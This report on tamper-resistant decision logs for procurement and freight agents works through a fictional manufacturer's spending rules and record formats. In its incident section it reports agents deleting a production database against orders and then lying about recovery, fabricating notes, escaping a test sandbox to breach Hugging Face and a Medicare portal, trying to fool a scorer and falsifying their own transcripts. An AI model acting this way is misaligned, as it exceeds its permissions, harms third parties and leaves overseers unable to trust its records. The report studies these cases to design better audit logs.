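# Tamper-Resistant Decision Logs for Autonomous AI Agents, and Checking Logged Actions Against Set Limits

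## What is a decision log for an autonomous agent?

A decision log is an ordered set of records of what an AI agent proposed, what permission it had and what it did. Some companies now let software change purchase orders, book freight or re-route shipments without a person approving each step. When one of these actions turns out badly, a buyer, an auditor, an insurer or a court may need to know whether it stayed within the limits the company had set. A decision log is meant to answer that question, but it can do so only if the disputed action was recorded and nobody could have altered the records unnoticed.

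In this report, an agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as changing an order, without a person performing each step. It is usually built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot act on its own, so it runs inside a harness, the software that supplies it with information, carries out its requests and usually writes the log. Each request is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names one of the available tools and gives values for its parameters, such as an order number and a new quantity.

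Freight booking is a simple example. In November 2026, the freight forwarder Flexport opened its platform to its clients' own agents, according to Newsroom America's *Flexport Opens Its Freight Platform to AI Agents With MCP* (2026). (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools.) A client's agent can book a shipment at a rate the client has already negotiated, and the platform returns a booking ID and a transit time. The client can record the call and the result, and the booking ID lets someone later match that record with Flexport's.

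### One purchase-order change, step by step

A fictional manufacturer uses an agent to buy components and arrange freight. On Monday, the stock of a component from supplier A falls below what the production plan requires. The agent increases an open order from 1,000 to 1,300 units at €60 each, which adds €18,000.

1. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, the stock figures, the open order and a list of the tools it may call.
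2. The model returns a tool call with the order number, the new quantity of 1,300 and a reason. Nothing outside the harness has changed yet.
3. If the company has installed a gate, a component that every action must pass, the gate compares the call with the company's limits and allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a buyer.
4. The harness sends the call to the ERP system (enterprise resource planning software, in which a company keeps its orders, stock and accounts), using an account that belongs to the agent.
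5. The ERP system checks that this account may edit orders, stores the new quantity, adds an entry to its own change history and returns a confirmation.
6. The harness passes the confirmation back to the model, which may go on to draft a message to the supplier, and completes the record of the change in the log.

One of these steps can succeed when another fails. The ERP system may reject a change that the gate allowed. A network fault may also block the confirmation after the ERP system has stored the new quantity. The harness then records a failure, but the supplier still ships 1,300 units. The model's closing summary may also include an order change when the call never went through. A decision log therefore needs to record the proposal, the permission and the effect separately, and the model's summary is poor evidence of the effect.

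Commercial products often have a person review an agent's proposed change before it reaches the ERP system. Microsoft's *Procurement Agent overview (production-ready preview)* describes a workflow that starts with an email from a supplier. The agent determines whether the email confirms an order or asks for a change, identifies the fields that would change, and estimates the effect on inventory, production and customer deliveries. It then labels the request "Has impact" or "No impact". In both cases the purchaser makes the decision. The purchaser sees the original email beside the current order data and the proposed change, corrects the proposal if necessary, and applies it to the order.

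Microsoft's training page *Explain the capabilities of the Supplier Communications Agent* describes an agent that sorts suppliers' emails into confirmations, change requests, rejections and other categories. The agent highlights change requests for review. If a supplier writes that it cannot fulfil an order, the agent cancels the order, and the page mentions no review before the cancellation. Whether a person approved a given change can therefore depend on how the agent classified an email, and the order's final state in the ERP system may not show whether anyone approved it.

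### What companies report about their agents

Most published accounts of agents in purchasing and freight come from companies that sell or promote them. These accounts are often vague about whether a person or the software makes the final commitment on behalf of the company using the agent.

In purchasing, the better-described cases keep an approval step. Farmlands Cooperative, a New Zealand rural supplier, uses Microsoft's agent to read suppliers' emails and summarize the requested changes for staff to approve. Microsoft's *Reinventing source-to-pay with agentic ERP* says the agent automates half of the cooperative's purchase-order email traffic, a figure that covers email handling, not decisions. Coupa, which sells software for managing company spending, reported a similar arrangement for payments. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, one agent prepared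 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks in production. A human "or a separate system" then had to approve the release, so the final approver may not be a person.

Katana, which sells inventory software, goes further in a November 2026 release, saying that its product can raise purchase orders automatically under rules each business sets. But Katana also says in the release that the product creates the order "in one click", which suggests that a person still has to click to create it.

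Claims about freight are bolder. C.H. Robinson (2026), a large US logistics provider, says that hundreds of connected agents work in its operations, that they process orders in 90 seconds and that it has automated appointments across 42,000 locations. In October 2025 it said that its systems anticipate disruptions and reroute freight before delays occur. Logistics Update Africa's *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays*, a later account of the company's ocean and air business, gives more detail on how the agents divide the work. One can suggest the port and the inland route, while another chooses the center where loads from several shippers go into one container. Because the second agent chooses rather than suggests, it may commit the company without anyone else's decision.

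Walmart and Flexport are cited as proof that agents already run supply chains alone. *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, an article for manufacturers by the US law firm Foley, states that Walmart uses agentic AI for autonomous replenishment and re-routing, and that Flexport's agents autonomously manage about 40% of its freight forwarding. The companies' own statements support part of the Walmart claim, but there is no good evidence for the Flexport claim.

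Walmart (2025) says that its Self-Healing Inventory system detects overstocks and sends the goods to stores that need them, and that this has saved more than $55 million. But Walmart lists this system separately from its "Agentic AI Tools", which answer employees' questions and recommend next steps. Indira Uppuluri, who heads the retailer's supply chain technology, told Supply Chain Dive that forecasting tools can adjust replenishment schedules and that systems correct problems "without requiring constant manual intervention". In a CIO Dive interview carried by CFO Dive (2026), she said that in sudden disruptions such as a fire, the systems come up with actions and employees "take those recommendations and implement them". An undated Walmart page credits agents with "deciding where inventory lives". These statements may well describe different systems. Together they show that re-routing and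 some replenishment are automatic, but not how much of either a language-model agent does or how often a person signs off. The label matters less for logging, because any automatic system can send goods to the wrong place and leave someone asking why.

The Flexport figure of 40% is weaker. It also appears in CallSphere's *Agentic AI in Supply Chain*, a blog post by a company that sells AI voice agents. The post attributes the figure to a Flexport announcement of March 2026, but its source list is empty. Flexport (2026), a release from February 2026, describes an agent that combines shipments from several vendors into one container and says that Flexport can execute the recommendation "while still giving companies control". The Loadstar reports that Flexport's chief executive, Ryan Petersen, told an industry conference that the company was accelerating its efforts to automate large parts of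 forwarding. Neither source gives a share of operations, so the 40% figure is not reliable unless Flexport confirms it.

The public record shows agents that prepare purchasing decisions at scale, and some systems that carry out freight and stock movements on their own. There is less evidence of agents changing the value of purchase orders without approval, though some products on sale allow this within preset rules.

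### The manufacturer's limits and one week of events

A company that gives an agent this freedom needs to set limits on it. Foley advises manufacturers to set thresholds for money, volumes and routing changes beyond which the agent must turn to a person. The firm bases this advice on hypothetical failures. In one, an agent orders too much because demand data were duplicated. In another, an agent mistakes a data lag for a late delivery and pays for air freight. In a third, an agent re-routes temperature-sensitive goods through extreme temperatures that ruin them. The fictional manufacturer has four such decision boundaries, meaning limits set in advance on what the agent may do alone.

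| Rule | Decision boundary |
| --- | --- |
| R1 | No single order increase above €20,000 without a buyer's prior approval |
| R2 | No more than €50,000 of unapproved increases per supplier in any seven days |
| R3 | No re-route that adds over €4,000 of freight without approval |
| R4 | Temperature-sensitive goods travel only on refrigerated lanes |

R2 exists because R1 alone would let the agent raise the same supplier's orders by €19,999 every day. R4 has nothing to do with money, and no approval lifts it. (A lane is a regular freight route between two places.)

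Monday's change is the first of five events in one week.

| Event | Day | Action | Added cost | Agent's log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E1 | Monday | Order increase, supplier A | €18,000 | Present |
| E2 | Tuesday | Order increase, supplier A | €19,000 | Present |
| E3 | Wednesday | Re-route of a temperature-sensitive adhesive | €3,200 | Present |
| E4 | Thursday | Order increase, supplier A | €17,000 | Present |
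| E5 | Friday | Order increase, supplier B | €26,000 | Absent, though the ERP system holds the change |

No buyer approved any of E1 to E4.

### Decision logs and debugging logs

Most software already writes logs, and the manufacturer's developers will have one for the agent. It is usually a debugging log, which helps them find faults. It holds error messages, response times, repeated attempts and often the model's full input and output. Developers change how much detail it records, keep only a sample of entries when traffic is heavy, and delete old entries after some days or weeks to save space. This is reasonable for debugging, because a fault that matters will usually occur again.

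A disputed order happens only once, and the person who judges it may come from outside the development team and arrive months later. A decision log therefore needs a record of every relevant action, a retention period that the company fixes in advance, and protection against edits by the team whose system is in question. The same harness can write both the decision log and the debugging log. For E1, the debugging log might show that the call to the ERP system succeeded on the second attempt after 400 milliseconds. The decision log would show the order, the old and new quantities, the added €18,000, the version of the rules in force, the absence of a buyer's approval and the ERP system's confirmation.

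*Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* (Zhang, 2026), an opinion piece for supply managers, describes a hypothetical dispute in which this difference matters. A buyer's system places orders during a temporary price spike, slightly above historical thresholds but within its programmed tolerance, and the invoices differ from the expected cost by 12 percent. The supplier insists that it received a valid order, but the buyer's procurement team replies that the system had no authority to buy at that price in such a market. To resolve this, the two sides need to know which tolerance applied when the system placed the order and what price it had received as input, and a trace of software errors would probably contain neither.

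According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the log should provide auditability, which means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. The paper asks developers to capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and "reasoning traces", such as the plans that the agent rejected. The deployer, the company that puts the agent to work, is responsible for protecting the log. Here, the deployer is the manufacturer.

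### Changed records and missing records

A tamper-proof record is one that nobody can change. No ordinary computer log is tamper-proof, because whoever administers the machine can delete the file. A tamper-evident record can still be changed, but someone who checks it can detect the change. For example, a thief with bolt cutters can cut the numbered bolt seal on a shipping container, but the consignee will see that someone has cut it.

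"Tamper-resistant" is the looser term, covering measures that hinder changes as well as measures that expose them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three: append-only storage, which accepts new records but refuses edits to old ones; records linked by hashes; and anchoring, which deposits a hash of the log with a service outside the owner's control. According to the paper, without such measures an attacker who takes over an agent could erase the evidence of the takeover. The paper also reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, through its cybersecurity center, has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves. The agent, like outside attackers and the company's own staff, must therefore not be able to rewrite the log.

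A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public mathematical function computes from data of any size. The same data always produce the same hash, and changing even one character almost certainly produces a different one. Anyone who saved a record's hash can later compute the hash again and compare the two to see whether the record has changed. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it, which extends this check to the whole log.

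Suppose someone changes the amount in E2 from €19,000 to €9,000 in the manufacturer's log the following week. The log has then lost its integrity, the property that stored records have not changed since the harness wrote them. Comparing the log's hash with an earlier one will expose the edit. With E5, the log instead lacks completeness, the property that every relevant action has a record. If the harness never wrote a record of E5, every hash still matches because no stored record has changed.

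*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof of this. The week could have gone two ways. In the first, the agent takes only the four actions in the log. In the second, it also takes a fifth that breaks a rule, and the harness doesn't record it. The signed records are the same in both cases, and so is any hash of them that an independent party holds. Both cases therefore pass every check, and someone who has only the log cannot tell which happened. The paper concludes that signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of the records a company submits cannot establish that its agent kept to the rules. Establishing this would take independent records in which any violating action would have shown up.

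The paper also cites a recent preprint in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's log about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The test was small, but the proof would predict the hash chain's failure to flag omissions. The chain missed the fabrications for a related reason. It checks only integrity, meaning that a record has not changed since the harness wrote it, so it cannot detect a record that was false from the start.

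The manufacturer's ERP system happens to be a second writer, a system outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same order changes. Without that record, no one would know about E5. The €26,000 entry alone does not show whether the agent made the change or a buyer entered it by hand. The first thing to check is the account under which the ERP system stored it.

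## What has gone wrong with agents' records so far?

Investigators of real incidents have had to work with records that were incomplete, partly false or held by another company. Few of these incidents involve orders or shipments, but anyone looking into E5 would also have to find out which records exist, who holds them and what they can settle.

### What the agent wrote about itself

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs software on a user's instructions, deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin, who was posting about the project on X, said he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried Replit's restore function and it worked.

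Lemkin had the conversation, and Replit had the earlier versions of the database. The conversation showed what he had told the agent to do. It could not be relied on to show whether the data still existed, because the agent's statement about that was false, or why the agent had acted. The agent wrote that it had panicked, but a language model generates such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context, and the explanation may have nothing to do with the cause.

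The agent's authority was unclear as well. Lemkin had set his limit only as an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete the live database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion should never have been possible and announced that the company would separate live databases from development ones. The manufacturer would be in Lemkin's position if it wrote R1 only into its agent's standing instructions, because the ERP system would accept an increase of €26,000 from any account with permission to edit orders.

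False statements can also end up in the notes an agent keeps for its own use. In spring 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, dealt with wholesalers, set prices and answered customers. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's account of the trial, reports that the agent's notes included an entry about a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place.

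Anthropic could disprove that entry by asking its own staff. If the manufacturer's agent noted that supplier A had agreed to a lower price, the manufacturer would have to ask supplier A to check. The shop was an experiment with small sums, so it does not show how a buyer and a supplier would settle a disagreement over such an entry.

### The logs at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 produced a much larger set of records. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

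Hugging Face held its own platform's logs and recovered others from an outside computer that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, refers to "more than 17,000 recorded events" and calls them the full log of the attacker's actions. The company later published a technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline gives a count of about 17,600 actions over about four and a half days, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to another passage, which skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

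In the timeline, Hugging Face says that 17,600 is the number of actions it was "able to recover", and that it retrieved only "some of the agent logs" from the outside computer. The figure is therefore a minimum. The "full" log in the first disclosure can only have meant everything the company had at that point.

Hugging Face also had trouble reading what it had recovered. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and the company deciphered most but not all of them. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that reconstructing the actions by hand was impractical, so it used language models. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator's copy of an attack from a real one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that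 anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. A company that plans to use a model to read its logs should test that model on realistic records before an incident.

These logs showed much about what the intruders had reached and which credentials they had taken, but not whose agents they were. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model the agents ran on. OpenAI did not know either. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

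The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI staff following up an internal alert from the day before found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, and said its own investigation had turned up the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. This was an improvised form of reconciliation, the comparison of two records in both directions to find what either one lacks. Hugging Face's records showed the damage but did not identify who caused it, and OpenAI's records of its agents' strange behavior did not identify the victim.

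### Alerts that people misread

OpenAI had received warnings well before 19 July. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. The staff who responded traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were leaving each other messages in an internal package repository that they were supposed to use only for installing software. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

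On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the repository unavailable, responders found that someone had created an unauthorized user and changed the configuration. They took the repository offline and preserved its storage. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four days later. The company writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the report as an admission that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

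Software flagged the records and people looked at them, but the test still went on. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This monitoring examines the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions.

OpenAI had also given many of its test agents the same credential for the repository. An entry made under a shared credential shows that some agent acted, but not which one. For the manufacturer's missing record of E5, the ERP system's change history can show whether the change came from the purchasing agent's account. But if the agent shares that account with three buyers, the history cannot show which of the four made the change.

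### What outside investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine its records, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

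The investigators used these to work out that about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They could also trace many messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and follow how some agents assigned work to others.

Hugging Face, working mainly from a record of actions, concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes the attack as an attempt to obtain solutions. A log of actions can support more than one explanation of why an agent acted. This matters less for a limit such as R1, which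 an unapproved increase of €26,000 breaks whatever the reason.

To test how complete their records were, the investigators also picked 100 board messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it. Most transcripts had gaps. When the system reset an agent's computing environment, it erased the latest part of that agent's transcript. Other transcripts broke off early. A large group of agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, and the investigators could not find out why. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services, which the board's records did not cover.

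The transcripts also gave only an approximate start and end time for each agent, and no times for individual actions. The investigators devised a way to estimate the missing times and checked it against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Such estimates may be good enough for reconstructing an attack. They would be less useful for checking R2, which limits unapproved increases in any seven days, because an error of a few hours could move an order into or out of that period.

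OpenAI controlled access to all of this. It set the dates in scope and agreed on the questions with the investigators, who could ask for data but could not search its systems themselves. On their first visit, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in their drafts that this set was limited, and OpenAI later gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search, some of which were also in the first set. They write that the extra data led them to expand and revise their report significantly. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, though the investigators state that, apart from the cases they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They describe OpenAI as forthcoming. A company in a dispute over money might be less forthcoming, and an investigator with only the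 first 285 transcripts would have had a poorer picture and might not have known how much was missing.

Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, a reading agent did not explicitly say that a plainly malicious act was malicious. The investigators checked samples by hand but could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

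### Transcripts that agents altered

Some agents have falsified parts of their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. These transcripts showed commands the agent had not run, or results its commands had not produced. In one example, a command that should have printed one word appeared to print another.

Judging by their written reasoning, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer. They thought it would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The alterations that investigators found were all small trials and easy to spot, and the transcripts still showed the agents preparing them. But the search had missed some known cases, and a subtler alteration would have been harder to find. Qin, Schmotz and colleagues also report in a 2026 preprint that agents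 in tests have altered their own traces.

In its report, however, OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the graders and monitors read a different log or OpenAI's statement omits the cases that the investigators found. Wijk and colleagues' account is better supported because it includes a count and an example. It would be unsafe to assume that a transcript is accurate just because the agent had no permission to edit it.

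These entries were already false when the system wrote them. The investigators also looked for agents that had changed or deleted older records. They found many attempts and no successes, but they could not rule out that an attempt had succeeded. Agents had gained administrator access to the machines hosting the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents until 20 July.

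### The Medicare portal

The review that followed the Hugging Face incident found an earlier incident, in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government learned of the access almost three months after it happened.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled on 23 November. OpenAI had noted the access by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, and the agency saw the email the next day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post based on Guardian reporting, adds that the email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency told Australia's signals intelligence service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

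The delay had several causes, and better logs would have shortened only part of it. Up to 55 days passed before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, although it had the records. Another 29 days passed between 12 August and the email. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. After the email arrived, the agency took 12 days to ask for more.

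OpenAI still had the records of its agent's activity from earlier training and testing. If it had deleted them after a month, as a company might with debugging logs, the review in August might have found nothing. Nobody on the Australian side had noticed the access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised an investigation that would also cover why the government's systems had failed to detect it.

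OpenAI said that its review "found no evidence of patient records being accessed". The strength of this evidence depends on whether the records it reviewed would have shown such access. The METR investigators' transcripts, from another set of OpenAI's agents a few weeks later, had gaps and some false entries. The portal's own logs for 18 June would be better evidence, if someone kept them for the 84 days before the email arrived. A decision log's retention period should therefore cover the time it may take to discover a problem as well as the time needed to investigate it.

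### Which failures a hash chain would expose

The incidents involve several failures. A hash chain directly addresses only one of them, the possible editing of older records, and the others call for different measures. If OpenAI had deposited a daily hash of the message board's contents with an outside party, the investigators could have checked whether the entries from before 19 July had changed.

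| Failure | Where it occurred | What could have exposed or prevented it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing records | Transcripts cut short by resets; agents' logs that Hugging Face never recovered | A separate record of the same actions |
| Records false when written | Altered transcripts; the shop agent's note of a meeting | Comparison with a system or person outside the agent's reach |
| Possible later edits | The message board after 19 July | An earlier hash in someone else's hands |
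| Late discovery | The June alert at OpenAI; the Medicare portal | Regular review by people who know what a breach looks like and whom to tell |
| Unclear authority | Lemkin's instruction to Replit's agent | A limit that software enforces outside the conversation |
| Unclear identity | The shared credential at OpenAI | A separate account for each agent |
| Records in another party's hands | OpenAI's transcripts; Hugging Face's platform logs | An agreement on access made before any dispute |

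## What must each record contain?

A record can settle a dispute only if it includes the facts needed to decide it. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, for example, lacked the times of individual actions. The manufacturer can work out in advance which facts it will need from its four decision boundaries. Checking R1 to R3 requires amounts, suppliers, dates and approvals, and checking R4 requires the kind of goods and the type of lane.

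### Eight fields for each action

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype logger that stores eight fields for each action an agent takes. Each field holds the answer to a question someone may ask later.

| Field | What it holds | Later question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | The tool and the arguments that the model proposed | What did the agent try to do? |
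| Policy evaluation | The rules that applied, their version and each verdict | Did the action pass the limits in force at the time? |
| Human approval | The approver, the time and the text the approver saw | Did a person agree to this particular action? |
| Execution | The exact command that went to the tool | Did the software do what the model proposed? |
| Effects | The outside system's response, the resulting change or an error | What changed in the world? |
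| Context provenance | The sources the agent read, with their hashes, and whether it was working in a test or live system | What information did the agent act on? |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software, its tools and any add-ons | Which version of the software acted? |
| Delegation provenance | The agent that asked for the action, and the authority it passed on | Who asked for this, and could they? |

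Intent and execution usually match, but a mismatch can be expensive. Suppose the model proposes 1,300 units and a faulty tool orders 1,300 boxes of ten. The intent field shows that the model proposed the right quantity, the execution field shows what the harness sent, and the code provenance identifies the version of the faulty tool.

A buyer's name in the approval field is poor evidence of approval, because it shows only that some software wrote it there. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a digital signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check with a matching public key. They also recommend keeping the text that the approver saw. A buyer who clicked "yes" under "Update order for supplier B?" agreed to less than one who was shown the figure of €26,000.

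Context provenance matters most when an action stayed within every limit but was still a mistake. In Foley's hypothetical case of duplicated demand data, the order might well pass R1, and only a record of what the agent had read would lead anyone to the duplicate. Delegation provenance matters when agents give each other work. If the purchasing agent asks a separate freight agent to re-route a shipment, the freight agent's record links to that request in the purchasing agent's log and shows how much authority came with it.

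Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the one record that showed a safety check on a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them right, while a query on the policy field returned only the right record. A text search for whether another agent had requested the action returned 13 matches, again with one right. The size of the advantage may differ in other settings, because the researchers wrote both the scenarios and the queries, and they compared their format with a plain log, not with a commercial monitoring product. The format needed little extra storage. An average record grew from 272 to 476 bytes, so 10,000 actions would take less than five megabytes.

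### A full record of E3

On Wednesday a carrier reported a delay, and the manufacturer's agent moved a shipment of adhesive to another lane. A full record of that event could look like this.

| Field | Record of E3 |
| --- | --- |
| Identification | Event E3, Wednesday, 10:42:07; agent account "purchasing-agent"; shared identifier 7F31 |
| Intent | Change the route of shipment 2207 from lane L-31 to lane L-48 |
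| Policy evaluation | Rules version 12. R3: added freight €3,200, limit €4,000, allow. R4: goods class "temperature-sensitive", lane type "refrigerated", allow |
| Human approval | None requested, none given |
| Execution | Route change for shipment 2207 to lane L-48, sent to the freight platform at 10:42:09 |
| Effects | Platform confirmed at 10:42:11 with a new booking ID; freight rose from €5,100 to €8,300 |
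| Context provenance | Live system; carrier's delay notice (hash); ERP entry for the adhesive (hash); lane table of that morning (hash) |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the harness, the freight tool and its settings |
| Delegation provenance | No other agent involved |

Someone who trusts this record can tell whether the agent followed both freight rules. The re-route added €3,200, which is under the limit in R3, and the adhesive went by a refrigerated lane, as R4 requires.

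The tool call specified only a shipment and a lane, so the harness had to look up the goods class and the lane type and copy them into the record. The eight fields do not specifically require these values. The context field holds hashes of the sources, but an auditor cannot learn anything about lane L-48 from a hash of the lane table without also having the table. A company could therefore fill in all eight fields and still be unable to answer the question in R4.

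Suppose the harness had left out the words "temperature-sensitive" and "refrigerated". The record would still show the shipment, the cost, the booking and the software version. But it would look the same if lane L-48 had no refrigeration and the adhesive had spoiled on the way, so nobody could tell from it whether the agent followed R4, and the verdict would be undecidable.

The record still has the gate's "allow" for R4, but that is only the gate's conclusion. If the gate had the wrong goods class for the adhesive, the record would contain the same "allow". An auditor could look up lane L-48 in the freight platform today, but the carrier may have changed its equipment since Wednesday. A saved copy of Wednesday's lane table would help, because the auditor could check it against the hash in the record.

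### Why more records do not help

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states the general result behind this example. An auditor can decide whether a rule was followed only if they can recover every field the rule requires from the records bearing on that rule, taken together. If a required field appears in none of those records, the rule is undecidable, however many events the log contains. Logging more re-routes in the same format would therefore only add cases that nobody could check against R4.

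The paper calls this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the definition. It is still useful because a company can test its log format against its rules before the agent acts. For R1, the manufacturer needs the old and new quantities, the price, and the time and scope of any approval. For R2, it also needs the supplier and a reliable date for every increase.

The definition is slightly too strict for rules with a threshold. Read literally, it implies that a log without an approval field could never show whether an action complied with R3, because checking R3 requires the added cost and any approval. But E3 added only €3,200, so it complied with R3 whether or not a buyer had approved it. The missing field would matter only when a re-route added more than €4,000 in costs.

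Nian and colleagues note that an auditor can sometimes infer from a message's style which agent wrote it, but cannot recover a field that left no trace in any surviving record. So the company has to decide what to record before it knows which action someone will dispute.

*Auditable Agents* also defines two measures of how much a log captures. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that have any record. Fidelity is the share of the facts needed to reconstruct an action's effect that the log preserves, averaged over the recorded actions. A log that records only "database queried", without the query or the result, can have full coverage but almost no fidelity.

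In the manufacturer's week, the agent's log has records for four of the five events, so coverage is 80%. Suppose reconstructing each action requires eight facts, and E3's record lacks two of them while the other three records are complete. Fidelity is then (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 1) / 4, or about 94%.

Calculating the coverage requires the ERP system's record of E5. The fidelity is 94%, but the two missing facts are the ones R4 depends on. The paper's third measure, the share of rules that the log can decide, shows this loss more clearly, falling from four out of four to three out of four for the four logged events.

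Some fields are needed to connect one record to another. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a hypothetical firm that requires a person's prior approval for every external email with an attachment. For one such email, the agent's log names no approval and lacks the identifier that would link it to other systems, and the firm has lost the approval server's log for that hour in a storage migration, so whether the email complied is undecidable. The shared identifier in E3's record provides this kind of link. The harness sends it with the route change, and the freight platform stores it with the booking.

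### Three drafts for a common format

Companies could compare logs more easily if everyone used the same fields. Several proposals are before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. All are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months, and none is a standard yet.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted by an individual, specifies twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. It has no mandatory field for a person's approval, and it requires the harness to store a tool's parameters only as a hash. For E1, the log would show that the agent called the order tool, but not that the quantity rose from 1,000 to 1,300. Checking R1 would therefore require the original call, which can be verified against the hash.

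Sharif chose hashes to protect privacy. A company that wants the original data for debugging must keep them in a separate system, linked by the record's identifier. This works if the company treats that second store as part of the decision log. If it deletes the store after a month, as it might with other debugging data, R1 becomes undecidable even though every official record survives. The draft seems to allow extra fields in a record's details, so the manufacturer could add the increase in euros without copying the whole call.

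The draft is stronger on timing, requiring every record to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. The software must record a refusal or an escalation to a person before the action could run, because a record written afterwards cannot prove that a check came first. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif asks for two records of any action that changes an outside system, one for the permission and one for the result. But the software that writes the record also supplies the "before" label, so the label is only as reliable as that software.

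The draft *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B., 2026) addresses this weakness by basing each record on the decision to allow or refuse an action, rather than on the completed action. A log of completed actions omits refusals and permissions that the agent never used, because neither results in an action. Suppose the manufacturer's agent proposes an increase of €26,000, the gate refuses it, and the agent then makes two increases of €13,000 each. A log of completed actions shows two ordinary orders. If the log also includes the refusal, the two orders look like a way round R1.

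The draft also requires a record when a waiting state begins. If the agent escalates an order to a buyer who never replies, a log that records only outcomes would have no record of the escalation.

According to B, a decision record needs four disclosures:

- whether the signature dates from the decision or from a later retrieval of the record
- what establishes that the decision came before the action, and whether the record's producer controls that evidence
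- whether the component that decided could also block the action
- how the software calculated any deadline

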